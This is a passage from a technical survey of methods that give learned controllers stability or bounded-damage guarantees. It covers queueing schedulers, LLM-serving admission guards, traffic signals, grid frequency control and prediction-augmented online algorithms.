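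*Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (2026) uses the same handover, with a learned policy while the total backlog is at most H and BackPressure above that. It also requires the learned policy to keep at least one server working on a non-empty queue whenever any job is waiting, which rules out the completely idle policy in the example above.

### Rewarding stability during training

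Training can also discourage instability without a guard. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek et al., 2024) adds the change in a Lyapunov function, V, to the cost that the learner is trained to minimise. If V is the squared queue length, completing a job from a queue of ten lowers V by 19, from 100 to 81, whereas the ordinary cost, the number of jobs waiting, falls by only 1. Random arrivals can easily hide a change that small. The method, called STOP, also compresses long queue lengths onto a logarithmic scale before passing them to the network, so that unfamiliar backlogs differ less from familiar ones.

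In a two-queue network, an ordinary learner sent the server to an empty queue in about 40 per cent of its decisions, while a learner with the extra term soon stopped doing this. The ordinary learner was unstable in all six test cases. STOP matched or beat MaxWeight in four of them, although MaxWeight had information about the service rates that STOP lacked. At the highest load, every algorithm was unstable.

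Pavse and colleagues prove that the extra term does not change which policy is best. The changes in V over a run add up to its final value minus its starting value. If V stays finite, that difference divided by the length of the run approaches zero as the run gets longer. The proof doesn't establish that training finds the best policy or that the queues stay finite along the way, so the evidence for stability comes from the simulated runs.

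One of the unguarded methods that Wigmore and colleagues tested, a variant of STOP, stabilised only the smallest of their four networks, and did so in only three of five runs. They had modified the algorithm and tuned its settings on that network, so this may not be a fair test of the original. It does show that success in one set of networks doesn't guarantee success in another. Reward design is still useful when no stable fallback is known, and a designer who has a fallback can use both.

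### Reserving places for a protected class

A finite backlog doesn't guarantee that a customer who has paid for answers within two seconds will get them on time. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (Tsai, 2026) describes a guard for response-time promises like this one. The guard is a single-author prototype for servers that run large language models, and most tests used one machine with two V100s, which are older graphics processors.

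The server receives protected requests, for which the operator has promised a deadline, and other requests that it handles if it can. A learned component predicts delays and proposes which requests to admit. In every one-second window, the guard reserves a fixed number of admissions, B, for protected requests. No other request can use these admissions, and the learned component can't refuse a protected request that is entitled to one. When a processing slot becomes free, the guard always gives it to a waiting protected request first. Unlike Simplex, this design has no handover, because the reservation always applies.

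Tsai separates promises that a guard can enforce one request at a time from those that it cannot. "Admit the first B protected requests in each window" is enforceable, because the guard can check the count and act whenever a request arrives. A promise about the 95th-percentile delay cannot be enforced this way, because no single late request breaks it and so there is no single decision at which a guard could prevent a violation. Suppose 95 per cent of requests must finish within two seconds and 10 of the first 100 are late. The on-time rate is then 90 per cent, but it rises to 95 if the next 100 are all on time. The percentile promise would hold if every protected request were admitted and met its own deadline, but this requires demand never to exceed the reservation.

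Meeting the deadline after admission depends on the server's speed. Suppose the server processes C requests at once and none takes longer than s seconds. A newly admitted protected request may find every slot occupied and wait up to s for one to become free. The protected requests in its window, at most B including itself, then run in batches of C. The total time is at most

s(1 + ⌈B/C⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Tsai's server had four slots and a measured ceiling of 0.66 seconds, so a reservation of four requests gives a bound of 1.32 seconds.

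This bound also assumes that the reserved work fits within capacity and that unfinished protected requests do not accumulate from one window to the next. Tsai does not prove the second condition. The 0.66-second ceiling on processing time also comes from measurement. The server processes requests in shared batches, so each one slows the others, and typical processing time rose from 0.39 to 0.46 seconds when unprotected traffic surged. A learned component that admits too much can therefore slow the protected class a little, and the proof holds only while processing time stays below the ceiling.

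### How well the reservation worked

In the main experiment, the learned component estimated delay with a formula fitted to 132 measurements. Tsai multiplied its predictions by four factors to vary how wrong they were, and ran each setting ten times. Without the guard, 86 to 94 per cent of protected requests missed a 1.82-second deadline. With the guard, none of the 2,880 protected requests missed it, and none were rejected.

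Requests in the same run share a queue, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Tsai therefore counts runs instead of requests. With no failures in ten runs at each setting, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Treating the requests as independent would lower that limit to about 0.5 per cent, which is far too optimistic. The time bound doesn't rule out failures either, because with the six places per second reserved in the experiment, the formula gives 1.98 seconds, which is longer than the deadline. In a companion set of runs, the slowest protected request took 0.92 seconds, probably because protected requests rarely arrived all at once.

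Serving the protected class first was essential. When the same requests were admitted but served in order of arrival, 71 per cent of the protected ones were late. This priority delays unprotected requests, and in one of the companion runs about 98 per cent of them missed their deadline. The guard does not guarantee that the backlog of unprotected requests stays finite.

Tsai also compared the guard with simpler methods. A single fixed limit on all traffic left 75 per cent of protected requests unmet, because other requests used up the admissions. A separate fixed limit for each class did as well as the guard on protected requests and on the amount of other work completed. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a reservation limits the harm a bad learner can do, but they do not show any benefit from using the learner.

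The server software's own priority setting also met a deadline of 1.28 seconds, but it admitted every request, and protected requests often had to wait for long-running work to finish. As the deadline tightened from 1.1 to 0.9 seconds, the share of protected requests that were late under the priority setting rose from 15 to 46 per cent, while the guard missed no deadlines. With a lighter reservation, the guard met deadlines as short as 0.6 seconds. At 0.35 seconds, which is less than the normal processing time, up to 49 per cent of protected requests were late. The guard also misses deadlines if the reserved load itself exceeds capacity.

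### Bursts, long requests and false labels

The guard reserves a fixed number of places per second, so it can protect only that many requests. When Tsai replayed bursty arrivals recorded from a real service, the guard admitted two-thirds of the protected requests, all of which were on time, and rejected the remaining third because they exceeded the reservation. Without the guard, about nine in ten protected requests went unmet. An operator who reports only the delay of admitted requests would record a perfect result in both this test and the main experiment, and would miss these rejections.

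Whether a rejection breaks the contract can depend on where the windows begin, so the contract and the guard must use the same windows. Suppose the reservation is three requests per second, and three requests arrive at 0.9 seconds and three more at 1.1. All six fall within the reservation if windows start on the whole second, but only three do if they start on the half second. In the bursty tests, offsetting the contract's windows could have turned 18 of 24 rejections for one model, and 9 of 15 for another, into breaches, although they were allowed under the guard's windows.

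The guard can admit excess work at low priority instead of rejecting it. With a loose deadline, this reduced the unmet share from 35 to 5 per cent. With a tight deadline, the extra work competed for slots, and the share of reserved requests that finished on time fell from 77 to 69 per cent. Tsai recommends rejecting excess work by default.

Counting requests also assumes that they are similar in size. In a test that mixed short and long answers, the long ones occupied the slots, and 62 per cent of admitted protected requests were late. A version that measured the reservation in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces, admitted only requests it could finish on time. But it did this by rejecting 38 per cent of the protected requests, and it was given each answer's length in advance, which a real server would have to estimate.

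Finally, the guard must correctly identify which requests are protected. Tsai assumes that the system sets each request's class from the customer's authenticated identity before any learned component handles it. To test the effect of wrong class labels, Tsai deployed Flow Control, a queueing layer for language-model servers on the Kubernetes cluster manager, with simulated servers. Five protected requests all met their deadlines when labeled correctly and all missed them when the labels were swapped. Tsai ran each case only once and injected the fault deliberately, so the test does not measure how often a deployed router mislabels requests. But a guard that took its labels from the learned component would be vulnerable to the same error.

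The learned component must also not control the number of slots, which machines run the work, or how long answers may be. A mistake in any of these could reduce the capacity that the reservation depends on, and the guard cannot create more.

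## Letting learning choose only among stable controllers

A designer can restrict training to a family of controllers after proving that every member makes the loop stable. This differs from a guard, which lets the learned component output anything and then overrides some of the outputs. Because no setting of the learned parameters can break the stability guarantee, the operator can retrain the model, or let it learn on the live system, without a new proof.

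Suppose a network sets the gain k in u = −kx at every step of the scalar loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), but can output only values between 0.3 and 2.1. The next state is (1.2 − k)x, and 1.2 − k lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so the deviation shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. This holds regardless of the network's size, training data or mistakes. The loop also has no fallback controller, so the network cannot learn to depend on one.

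Switching between controllers can make the loop unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a plant has two state variables, x and y. Under controller A, the next x is 2y and the next y is 0. Under controller B, the next x is 0 and the next y is 2x. Either controller, used alone, brings every state to zero within two steps. But if the learner starts at x = 1, y = 0 and alternates between them, B moves the state to x = 0, y = 2, then A moves it to x = 4, y = 0, and the state continues to grow fourfold every two steps. The scalar family avoids this because x² falls under every permitted gain. A family needs either one Lyapunov function that works for all its members or a limit on how much the function can rise at each switch.

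### The MaxWeight proof

MaxWeight, which appeared earlier as a fallback for learned schedulers, can also serve as the framework for one, because its stability proof requires very little of the chosen schedule. Walton and Xu sketch the proof with a differential equation, and a discrete-time version takes only a few lines.

Let V be the sum of the squared queue lengths. In one slot, queue j gains a_j jobs and loses d_j, so its square changes by 2Q_j(a_j − d_j) + (a_j − d_j)². Only a limited number of jobs can arrive or leave in a slot, so the last terms add up to at most some constant B. If λ_j is the average arrival rate at queue j, then

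E[change in V] ≤ B + 2ΣQ_jλ_j − 2ΣQ_jd_j.

The scheduler affects only the last sum, and MaxWeight makes that sum as large as possible.

If the arrival rates lie strictly inside the capacity region, every rate could rise by some small ε and still fit. Some mix of schedules therefore serves each queue at an average rate of at least λ_j + ε. The best single schedule scores at least as high as the average of that mix, so ΣQ_jd_j ≥ ΣQ_j(λ_j + ε). Substituting this gives

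E[change in V] ≤ B − 2εΣQ_j,

which is negative once the total backlog exceeds B/(2ε). The Foster–Lyapunov theorem does the rest.

In the earlier example with a shared server, jobs arrive at rates of 1.6 and 1.2 per slot, and ε is 0.1. Giving the shared server to the first queue in 70 per cent of slots and to the second in the rest serves an average of 1.7 and 1.3 jobs per slot. With 30 and 10 jobs waiting, giving the server to the first queue scores 70 and giving it to the second scores 50. The mix averages 64, and the arrivals contribute 60. MaxWeight picks the schedule that scores 70. It does not need the 70:30 mix as an input, because the schedule it picks scores at least as high as the mix in every slot.

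### Which weights training can set

Suppose training assigns each queue a positive weight w_j, and the scheduler maximises Σw_jQ_jd_j. The same steps work with V = Σw_jQ_j², so every fixed set of positive weights keeps the queues stable. If training gives one class of job ten times the weight of another, the guarantee still holds. Walton and Xu also describe variants that replace Q_j with a suitable increasing function of it, and training could choose that function too.

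Weights that a network recomputes in every slot need a different argument, because a change in weight can raise V by much more than the drift lowers it. When 100 jobs are waiting in one queue, doubling its weight from 1 to 2 raises V by 10,000, while the drift at that backlog lowers V by only about 20 a slot. If the weights always stay between 1 and 1 + δ, the chosen schedule still scores at least 1/(1 + δ) of the maximum, and the proof holds as long as the arrival rates multiplied by 1 + δ fit inside the capacity region. In the example, arrivals use 2.8 of the 3 available units, so the weights can vary freely by about 7 per cent.

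Alternatively, the network can add a bonus between −c and c to each schedule's score. The chosen schedule's original score is then at most 2c below the best, and the drift is at most B + 4c − 2εΣQ_j. The system stays stable for every arrival rate inside the region, however erratic the bonus, but delays can grow. With B = 4 and ε = 0.1, a bonus limit of c = 10 raises the bound on the average backlog from 20 jobs to 220.

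Walton and Xu write that MaxWeight must multiply each queue's term by its service rate when job sizes are random, but *Stability and Instability of the MaxWeight Policy* states the theorem for random job sizes without that factor. The algebra above supports leaving it out if each queue has a single service rate, because a constant error in the rate acts like any other fixed weight. Errors matter, however, when a queue's service rate depends on which server handles it. Suppose server 1 completes 0.9 jobs per slot from queue A but only 0.2 from queue B, and server 2 does the reverse. If a model swaps these estimates, the scheduler sends each server to the wrong queue, and with 0.5 arrivals per slot at each queue, both queues grow by about 0.3 jobs per slot.

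The learner also cannot choose weights freely when jobs move on to further queues. In the earlier network, for example, MaxWeight needed weights based on the true loads, which BackPressure does not need.

### Traffic signals with a learned mix

Max-pressure control is the road-traffic version of BackPressure. The pressure of a traffic movement is the congestion behind the stop line minus the congestion on the roads it feeds. If 20 cars are waiting to enter a road that already holds 15, the pressure is 5. If 12 cars are waiting to enter an empty road, the pressure is 12, so they get the green light first. Each junction needs measurements only from its own approaches and exits.

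*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) combines two controllers that measure congestion differently. One counts vehicles with roadside detectors and divides the count by the length of the road. The other uses data sent by connected vehicles and adds up how long each has spent on its current road relative to the time it would take in free flow. At each junction, every 15 seconds, a learned policy sets the travel-time controller's share of influence, α, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

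Everything else is fixed. Each controller scores every phase (a set of movements that can safely have green together), and the program rescales each controller's scores so that its worst phase gets 0 and its best gets 1. The program then averages the two sets of scores, weighted by α, and selects the phase with the highest result. No phase may stay red for more than 180 seconds, and a 3-second yellow separates different phases. The learned policy can't give conflicting movements green together, because no phase includes them.

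Suppose the detector controller scores three phases 10, 30 and 20, and the travel-time controller scores them 8, 2 and 6. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the detector controller's scores become 0, 1 and 0.5, and the travel-time controller's become 1, 0 and 0.67. The second phase wins when α is 0.25, and the first wins when α is 0.75. When α is 0.5, the third phase wins with a combined score of 0.58, although neither controller ranks it first.

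Zhu and Tan prove that the queues stay stable under any non-anticipative choice of α, meaning one that uses only information available so far. The choice can differ between junctions and change at every decision. The proof first shows that averaging rescaled scores picks the same phase as some average of the raw pressures. Neighbouring junctions may use different averages, the limit on red time may rule out the best phase, and the junction holds its choice for 15 seconds. Because each road can hold only a limited number of cars, the total loss from these three effects is at most a constant, like the bounded bonus in the MaxWeight proof. Changing α also changes the Lyapunov function, but only in terms that road capacity keeps bounded. Only the queue of cars waiting outside the network can grow without limit, and α does not multiply it.

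This theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Zhu and Tan assume that the signal phases do not affect how fast waiting cars enter the network. They count a demand as stabilisable only if some reference policy makes a Lyapunov function fall in every traffic state where the outside queues are long. Taken literally, these two conditions require the entry roads to absorb cars faster than they arrive in every such state, whatever the signals do. The same argument would then prove stability for signals that chose phases at random. A full entry road admits no cars, so a network that can fill up does not meet this requirement. For the travel-time controller, they also assume that an occupied movement always discharges some traffic after enough green phases, which excludes permanent gridlock. The theorem is therefore good evidence that changing the mix adds no instability, but it does not show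 that the signals will prevent gridlock.

The performance tests simulated traffic on road networks from two Chinese cities, with five random seeds per method. In Qinzhou, demand rose from 11,000 to 15,000 vehicles an hour and then fell to 13,000, while the share of connected vehicles rose from 20 to 40 per cent and then fell to 30 per cent.

| Controller | Average delay, Qinzhou (45 junctions) | Average delay, Lianyungang (28 junctions) |
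|---|---|---|
| Detector counts only | 193.0 s | 191.9 s |
| Travel times only | 178.3 s | 172.2 s |
| Best fixed mix (α = 0.75) | 175.2 s | – |
| Learned mix, trained in the same city | 162.9 s | 163.4 s |
| Learned mix, trained in Qinzhou | – | 167.4 s |

In Qinzhou the learned mix cut delay by 15.6 per cent against the detector controller, 8.6 per cent against the travel-time controller and about 7 per cent against the best fixed mix. Throughput differed by about 0.3 per cent between the best and worst methods, and drivers stopped slightly more often under the learned mix than under the travel-time controller. When the policy was moved to Lianyungang without retraining, it gave 2.4 per cent more delay than one trained there, but it still beat both of the controllers it mixes.

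The learned mix gave more weight to detector counts when queues were long and to travel times when more connected vehicles were present. This helped when detectors failed. As detectors on 30 per cent of lanes went from missing 10 per cent of vehicles to missing 50 per cent, delay rose from about 194 to 221 seconds under the detector controller, but only from 164 to 168 under the learned mix. With more connected vehicles, the learned mix's advantage over the travel-time controller shrank to 2.9 per cent. Zhu and Tan did not test a learned policy that chooses phases directly, so their results can't show how much the restriction reduces performance.

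### Monotone controllers for grid frequency

When demand for electricity exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can adjust their power within moments. The usual rule, called droop control, changes the power in proportion to the frequency deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) replaces this proportional rule with a learned curve and proves that the grid stays stable as long as the curve is increasing.

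The reason is visible with a single generator. Let ω be the frequency deviation, M the generator's inertia, D its natural damping, p the power imbalance and u(ω) the power that the inverter withholds. Then

M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω).

The frequency can rest at the value ω* where p = Dω* + u(ω*). Take V = ½M(ω − ω*)², the energy of the deviation. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)).

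If u is increasing, the two brackets in the last product have the same sign, so the product is never negative. The deviation therefore dies away at least as fast as it would with no inverter. In a network, V also includes energy stored in the transmission lines. Each line delivers to one end whatever it takes from the other, so the line terms cancel and the argument still works. Cui and colleagues add a small cross term to V to obtain exponential convergence.

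Training must not be able to produce a falling curve. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) describes the construction, in which the curve is a sum of ReLUs that switch on at successive frequencies. If the ReLUs add slopes of 3, −2 and 4, the curve's slope is 3, then 1, then 5. Training can set the added slopes to any values whose running total never goes below zero.

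The proof needs no values for inertia, damping or line strength, so it still holds after changes to the grid that would invalidate a certificate for one plant model. But it assumes lossless lines, constant voltages and angle differences below 90 degrees between connected points. Cui and colleagues' claim that the loop settles from any state within that range of angles seems too strong, because a generator already moving fast relative to its neighbour can swing past 90 degrees, where the proof no longer applies.

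The monotone controllers outperformed the best linear droop controller and other learning methods in simulations with a more detailed generator model than the proof uses. Reinforcement learning without the monotone structure sometimes produced unstable controllers.

The guarantee is weaker than it may appear, since u = 0 also satisfies the inequality. It ensures that learning will not destabilise a grid that already settles by itself, but the method could not stabilise a plant that is unstable without control. The proof also assumes that the inverter responds instantly. Suppose M = 5, D = 1 and the inverter updates every 0.1 seconds. Once the slope of the curve exceeds about 100, each correction overshoots by more than the original deviation and the swings grow, even though the curve is increasing. A designer should therefore also cap the slope.

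Other researchers have extended this family of controllers. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) feeds the monotone network an accumulated error instead of the current deviation, with the aim of returning the frequency to its nominal value. For voltage, earlier designs gave each connection point its own one-input monotone network. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) lets points that can communicate share measurements, and replaces the separate conditions for each point with a looser condition on the points' joint response.

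### Families that contain every stabilising controller

For a plant with an accurate model, a designer can guarantee stability without excluding any stabilising controller. The method, internal model control, runs a copy of the plant model inside the controller. Take a loop that a simple controller has already stabilised,

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t) + w(t),

where v is an extra learned correction and w an outside disturbance. After each step, the controller subtracts 0.5x(t) + v(t) from the new state, which leaves exactly w(t). The learned part receives only these past disturbances.

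The learned correction does not affect the disturbance w, so its output never feeds back into its input. If bounded disturbances always produce bounded corrections, the loop stays bounded too. For disturbances of at most 1 and corrections of at most g, the state ends up within 2(1 + g) of zero. Conversely, every controller that stabilises this plant defines a stable mapping from disturbances to corrections, which the learned part could in principle reproduce.

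An inaccurate model reopens the feedback path. If the true factor is 0.5 + e, the subtraction leaves w(t) + ex(t), and the learned part now partly reacts to its own effects. Let g be the most by which it can amplify its input. The loop is then certain to remain stable if

2|e|(1 + g) < 1.

The more a learned correction can amplify its input, the more accurate the model must be. A correction that never amplifies tolerates a model error of up to 0.25, while one that amplifies at most threefold tolerates up to 0.125.

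*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) uses this approach for networks whose units can join and leave. It turns the stability requirement into a prescribed limit on the gain and builds that limit into the neural networks, so training can adjust their parameters freely. In a study of a direct-current microgrid, the learned corrections improved the voltage response compared with a stable decentralised controller alone. The tests included connecting a unit, disconnecting another and changing a load.

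### Good controllers that a family excludes

A narrower family can leave out the best controller. When both signal controllers in Zhu and Tan's design select the same phase, every value of α gives that phase, so the learned policy cannot choose a different one, even one that would prevent a jam two junctions away.

Wu, Shu and colleagues (2024) measure how much performance this restriction loses in *Learning-Based Adaptive Dynamic Routing with Stability Guarantee for a Single-Origin-Single-Destination Network*. They route jobs along three paths through five servers, using a formula with two learned numbers. One number, β, sets how heavily the formula counts jobs near the start of a path, and the other, γ, favours paths with a fast bottleneck. Their method came within 1.9 to 6.7 per cent of the performance of a standard neural-network method and needed at least 97.8 per cent less training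 time.

Their stability condition also tightens as the load rises. If all servers are equally fast, it requires 1 < γ < β < √(1/ρ), where ρ is the load. At a load of 0.8, β can go up to about 1.12, but at 0.95 only to about 1.03. If training chooses β = 1.1 for a forecast load of 0.8, the stability proof no longer applies once the load reaches 0.95. The operator must either know the highest load in advance or keep β close to 1 all the time.

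Sometimes every controller in the family is unstable. *Markov Decision Processing Networks* gives an example in which serving a job now affects what the system can serve later. Three servers become available one at a time, one per time slot, in a repeating cycle. Type 1 requests need only the first server, type 2 requests need only the second, and type 3 requests need all three together. In each cycle, a request of each type arrives with probability 0.4.

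This load is well within capacity. A scheduler can wait until all three servers are available and then serve either one type 3 request or one request each of types 1 and 2. If it chooses type 3 in half the cycles, it serves an average of 0.5 requests of each type per cycle, while only 0.4 arrive.

MaxWeight does not wait until it can serve a type 3 request. When the first server appears, serving a type 1 request scores the length of the type 1 queue, while a type 3 request scores zero because it can't be served yet. MaxWeight therefore uses the server for type 1 even if one type 1 request and a thousand type 3 requests are waiting. The same happens with the second server. A type 3 request is served only in cycles when no request of either other type is waiting, which is at most 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cycles. Since 0.4 type 3 requests arrive per cycle, their queue grows by at least 0.04 per cycle,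 or about 400 requests in 10,000 cycles.

Learned weights can't fix this, because any positive weight on the type 3 queue is still multiplied by a score of zero. The paper's policy instead plans ahead, using the queue lengths as rewards and looking for the long-run pattern of service that earns the most. This stabilises every load strictly inside the capacity region. The policy doesn't need arrival rates, but it does need a model of how each decision changes the servers available later. If that model were learned, the stability guarantee would again depend on its accuracy.

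## Bounding the damage by the size of the prediction error

A family of stable controllers can exclude the best one, and a guard can override good decisions along with bad ones. A designer can avoid both problems by using the prediction directly and proving a limit on how much a wrong one can degrade performance. The aim is a control cost close to the best possible when predictions are right, and within a fixed multiple of the best possible however wrong they are. Such a proof treats the model as a black box, so it still holds after retraining. It also requires no assumption about how often the model is right, unlike guarantees that rest on the statistical coverage of forecasts.

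### Consistency and robustness

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) brought this aim into control theory from the study of online algorithms, which must act before the whole input is available. Let ALG be the total cost of such an algorithm, and OPT the lowest total cost possible if the whole input were known in advance. The competitive ratio CR(ε) is the smallest number C for which ALG ≤ C·OPT whenever the prediction error is ε. An algorithm is β-consistent if CR(0) ≤ β, and γ-robust if CR(ε) ≤ γ for every ε.

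The two goals usually conflict. Suppose skis cost 1 a day to rent and 10 to buy, and a model predicts how long the season will last. A skier who trusts a prediction of a long season buys at once, and pays 10 for a season that might end after a day. A more careful skier rents at first, then buys on day 5 if the model predicts a long season and on day 20 if it predicts a short one. When a long season is correctly predicted, this skier pays 14 instead of 10. In the worst cases, a season predicted to be long ends on day 5 and the skier pays 14 instead of 5, or a season predicted to be short lasts at least 20 days and the skier pays 29 instead of 10. The general version of this method can guarantee a cost of at most 1.5 times the optimum when the prediction is correct and 3 times however wrong it is. If the skier trusts the model more, the guarantees can be 1.1 and 11 times.

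An algorithm can have good consistency and robustness values and still not be useful. Li and colleagues describe a controller that follows the forecasts until their accumulated error passes a tiny threshold, then ignores them permanently. It is 1-consistent, and over a long run it is almost as robust as any controller without forecasts. But if every forecast is off by 1 per cent, it soon stops using them. A useful bound therefore also has to cover errors between zero and the worst case.

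### λ-confident control

Add an outside disturbance w(t) to the scalar loop, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and suppose a model supplies a forecast ŵ(t). In the simplest version of the method, the feedback stays fixed at −0.7x and the controller cancels a share λ of the forecast, where λ lies between 0 and 1. This gives

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) − λŵ(t).

At λ = 0.5, a correct forecast cancels half the disturbance, and a forecast with the wrong sign increases it by half. If w is always 1, the state settles at 1 with the correct forecast and at 3 with the wrong-sign forecast, compared with 2 for a controller that ignores the forecast. With full trust, λ = 1, it settles at 0 or 4, respectively. The forecast is an external input that does not change the feedback, so the loop halves old deviations at each step in every case.

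Linear-quadratic control adds a cost for each step, here 0.56x² + u². With these weights, −0.7x is the best feedback for a controller without forecasts. The best controller with forecasts also looks ahead, and the λ-confident version scales that part:

u(t) = −0.7x(t) − 0.58λ[ŵ(t) + 0.5ŵ(t+1) + 0.25ŵ(t+2) + …].

For a constant disturbance, the long-run costs relative to the best possible are:

| λ | Correct forecast | Forecast with wrong sign |
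|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 15 |

For linear plants with any number of variables, Li and colleagues prove that

CR(ε) ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ · min{λ²ε/OPT + (1−λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT}.

Here ‖H‖ and C depend only on the plant and the cost weights. The error ε is a weighted sum of squared forecast errors, with less weight on errors about the distant future, and W is the same sum with the forecasts in place of their errors. The ratio is 1 when the forecasts are perfect and λ = 1. If λ = 0, the bound is 1 + 2‖H‖/C for any forecasts.

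Because of the term with W, the ceiling depends on how large the forecasts can be. If the model predicts a disturbance of 100 when the true one is 1, the simple controller with λ = 0.5 pushes back by 50, leaving a disturbance of 49 in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues assume that forecasts are bounded, which an operator can ensure by clipping them to the physically possible range.

Minimising the first expression in the bound gives λ = OPT/(OPT + Cε), so the right amount of trust depends on an error that nobody knows in advance. The self-tuning version estimates λ from the past. In the simple loop, this amounts to

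λ = Σwŵ / Σŵ²,

with the sums running over all earlier steps. If the forecasts have always been twice too large, this gives λ = 0.5, which cancels the disturbance exactly.

The bound for the self-tuning controller is

CR(ε) ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ε/(OPT + Cε) + a variation term.

The middle term never exceeds 2‖H‖/C, however large the error. The variation term is calculated by taking the largest change in the disturbance over each possible time lag, adding these up, doing the same for the forecasts, and squaring the total. It stays small if both sequences vary smoothly and settle down. If they keep fluctuating, it grows faster than OPT as the run gets longer, and the bound becomes useless. The proof also assumes that every estimate of λ falls between 0 and 1 and that the forecasts do not fade away.

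In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot follows a looping path that repeats every 60 steps, so the disturbance keeps changing. The self-tuning controller converged to the path at every level of forecast error they tried. In this test and in a simulation of electric-vehicle charging, it also came close to the best fixed λ for each error level. The theorem does not account for results this good.

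### When the model recommends the action

Many learned policies output an action instead of a forecast, so the model's output becomes part of the feedback. Blending that action with a trusted controller's can then make the loop unstable, even if each controller would stabilize it alone. This happens with the two controllers from the earlier switching example if the factor is changed to 3. Under the first, the next x is 3y and the next y is 0. Under the second, the next x is 0 and the next y is 3x. Either one alone brings the state to zero within two steps, but an equal blend makes the next x 1.5y and the next y 1.5x, so the state grows by half at every step.

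*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If a plant has at least two state variables and the controls can move each of them independently, then for almost any stabilising linear controller and any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second stabilising controller that makes the blend unstable.

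The remedy is to never let λ increase. It starts at 1, with the learned policy in full control, and drops by at least a fixed amount at every step until the state reaches the target exactly or λ reaches zero. After that, a linear controller runs alone. The loop is stable if this controller stabilises the known linear part of the plant and the unknown nonlinear part is weak enough, which in the scalar loop means that it changes by at most 0.29 per unit change in the state.

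This guarantee is limited. If λ falls by 0.1 per step, the learned policy can influence the plant for ten steps. A state that grows by 50% in each of those steps would reach 58 times its starting value before the linear controller brings it back. If noise, for example, keeps the loop from ever reaching its target exactly, the learned policy loses all influence within those ten steps. The bound on cost holds only if the learned policy's error is small, whereas the linear theory bounds the cost for an error of any size.

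In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the adaptive controller kept the pole up from large starting angles at which two of the four pretrained policies failed, although the mass and length in its linear model were off by about 50 per cent. For vehicle charging, Li and colleagues trained a policy on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. On later days, when people's charging habits had changed, the adaptive controller earned an average reward of 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the learned policy alone.

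In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) study the same blending problem in Markov decision processes, a general model in which each action incurs a cost and affects the probabilities of the next state. At each step, their algorithm takes the action a fraction λ of the way from the trusted policy's choice to the learned policy's. Its expected cost is at most 1 + O((1−λ)γ) times the optimal cost if the learned policy is perfect, and at most ROB + O(λγ) times the optimal cost whatever the learned policy does. ROB is the trusted policy's own ratio to the optimal cost, and γ is the size of the largest possible action.

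The paper then proves that no choice of λ lowers the order of both extra losses. At λ = 0.5, for example, the algorithm incurs extra loss even with a perfect learned policy, and a longer run does not help. This result covers only the paper's blending procedure with a fixed λ. It doesn't rule out a black-box method that adjusts its reliance on the learned policy as costs come in, and the paper lists more general procedures as an open question.

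The loss disappears if the learned policy also provides its estimate of the total future cost, known as a Q-value, because the algorithm can check that estimate. Suppose the estimated remaining cost is 100, the next step costs 5, and the new estimate is 110. The estimate should have fallen to 95, so the discrepancy is 15. The algorithm adds up these discrepancies and keeps its action closer to the trusted one as the total grows. With a suitable setting, it matches the optimum when the estimates are right, and when they are wrong, its ratio exceeds ROB by an amount that approaches zero as the run gets longer. The proof requires that the effects of past deviations fade over time under the trusted policy, as they do in a stable control loop.

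### Scheduling with predicted job sizes

On a single server that never idles while jobs are waiting, a wrong prediction cannot make the queue unstable at loads below one, but it can greatly increase delay. If job sizes are known, shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) gives the lowest mean time in the system. Under SRPT, the server always works on the job with the least processing time left, interrupting it when a shorter one arrives. Shortest predicted remaining processing time (SPRPT) instead ranks jobs by a model's estimate of their size, minus the processing time they have already received.

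The survey *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (Mitzenmacher and Shahout, 2025) reports the mean time jobs spend in the system when predictions are very noisy. Service times are random with a mean of 1, and the estimate for a job with service time x is exponentially distributed with mean x. About one job in ten therefore has an estimate below a tenth of its true service time.

| Load | First come, first served | SPRPT | SRPT |
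|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5.05 | 3.55 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Even poor predictions provide most of the benefit in these cases. A one-bit prediction of whether a job is short or long also helps a great deal. When job sizes vary more and the load is 0.95, jobs take an average of 58 time units under first come, first served, 9.8 using one-bit predictions with interruption, and 7.8 using full predictions.

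Good average performance under one model of error does not limit the damage that errors can do. If every estimate is between half and double the true size, a 100-minute job can have an estimate of 50. After 50 minutes, its predicted remaining time falls to zero and then below, so no new job can interrupt it, and one-minute jobs wait for up to 50 minutes. Under SRPT, they would go ahead of it until its last minute. If such long jobs become ten times longer and ten times rarer, the load and the relative error stay the same, but each one blocks ten times as many short jobs for ten times as long, so the average delay they cause rises tenfold. The long jobs can be made longer and rarer without limit, so SPRPT is not within any constant factor of SRPT.

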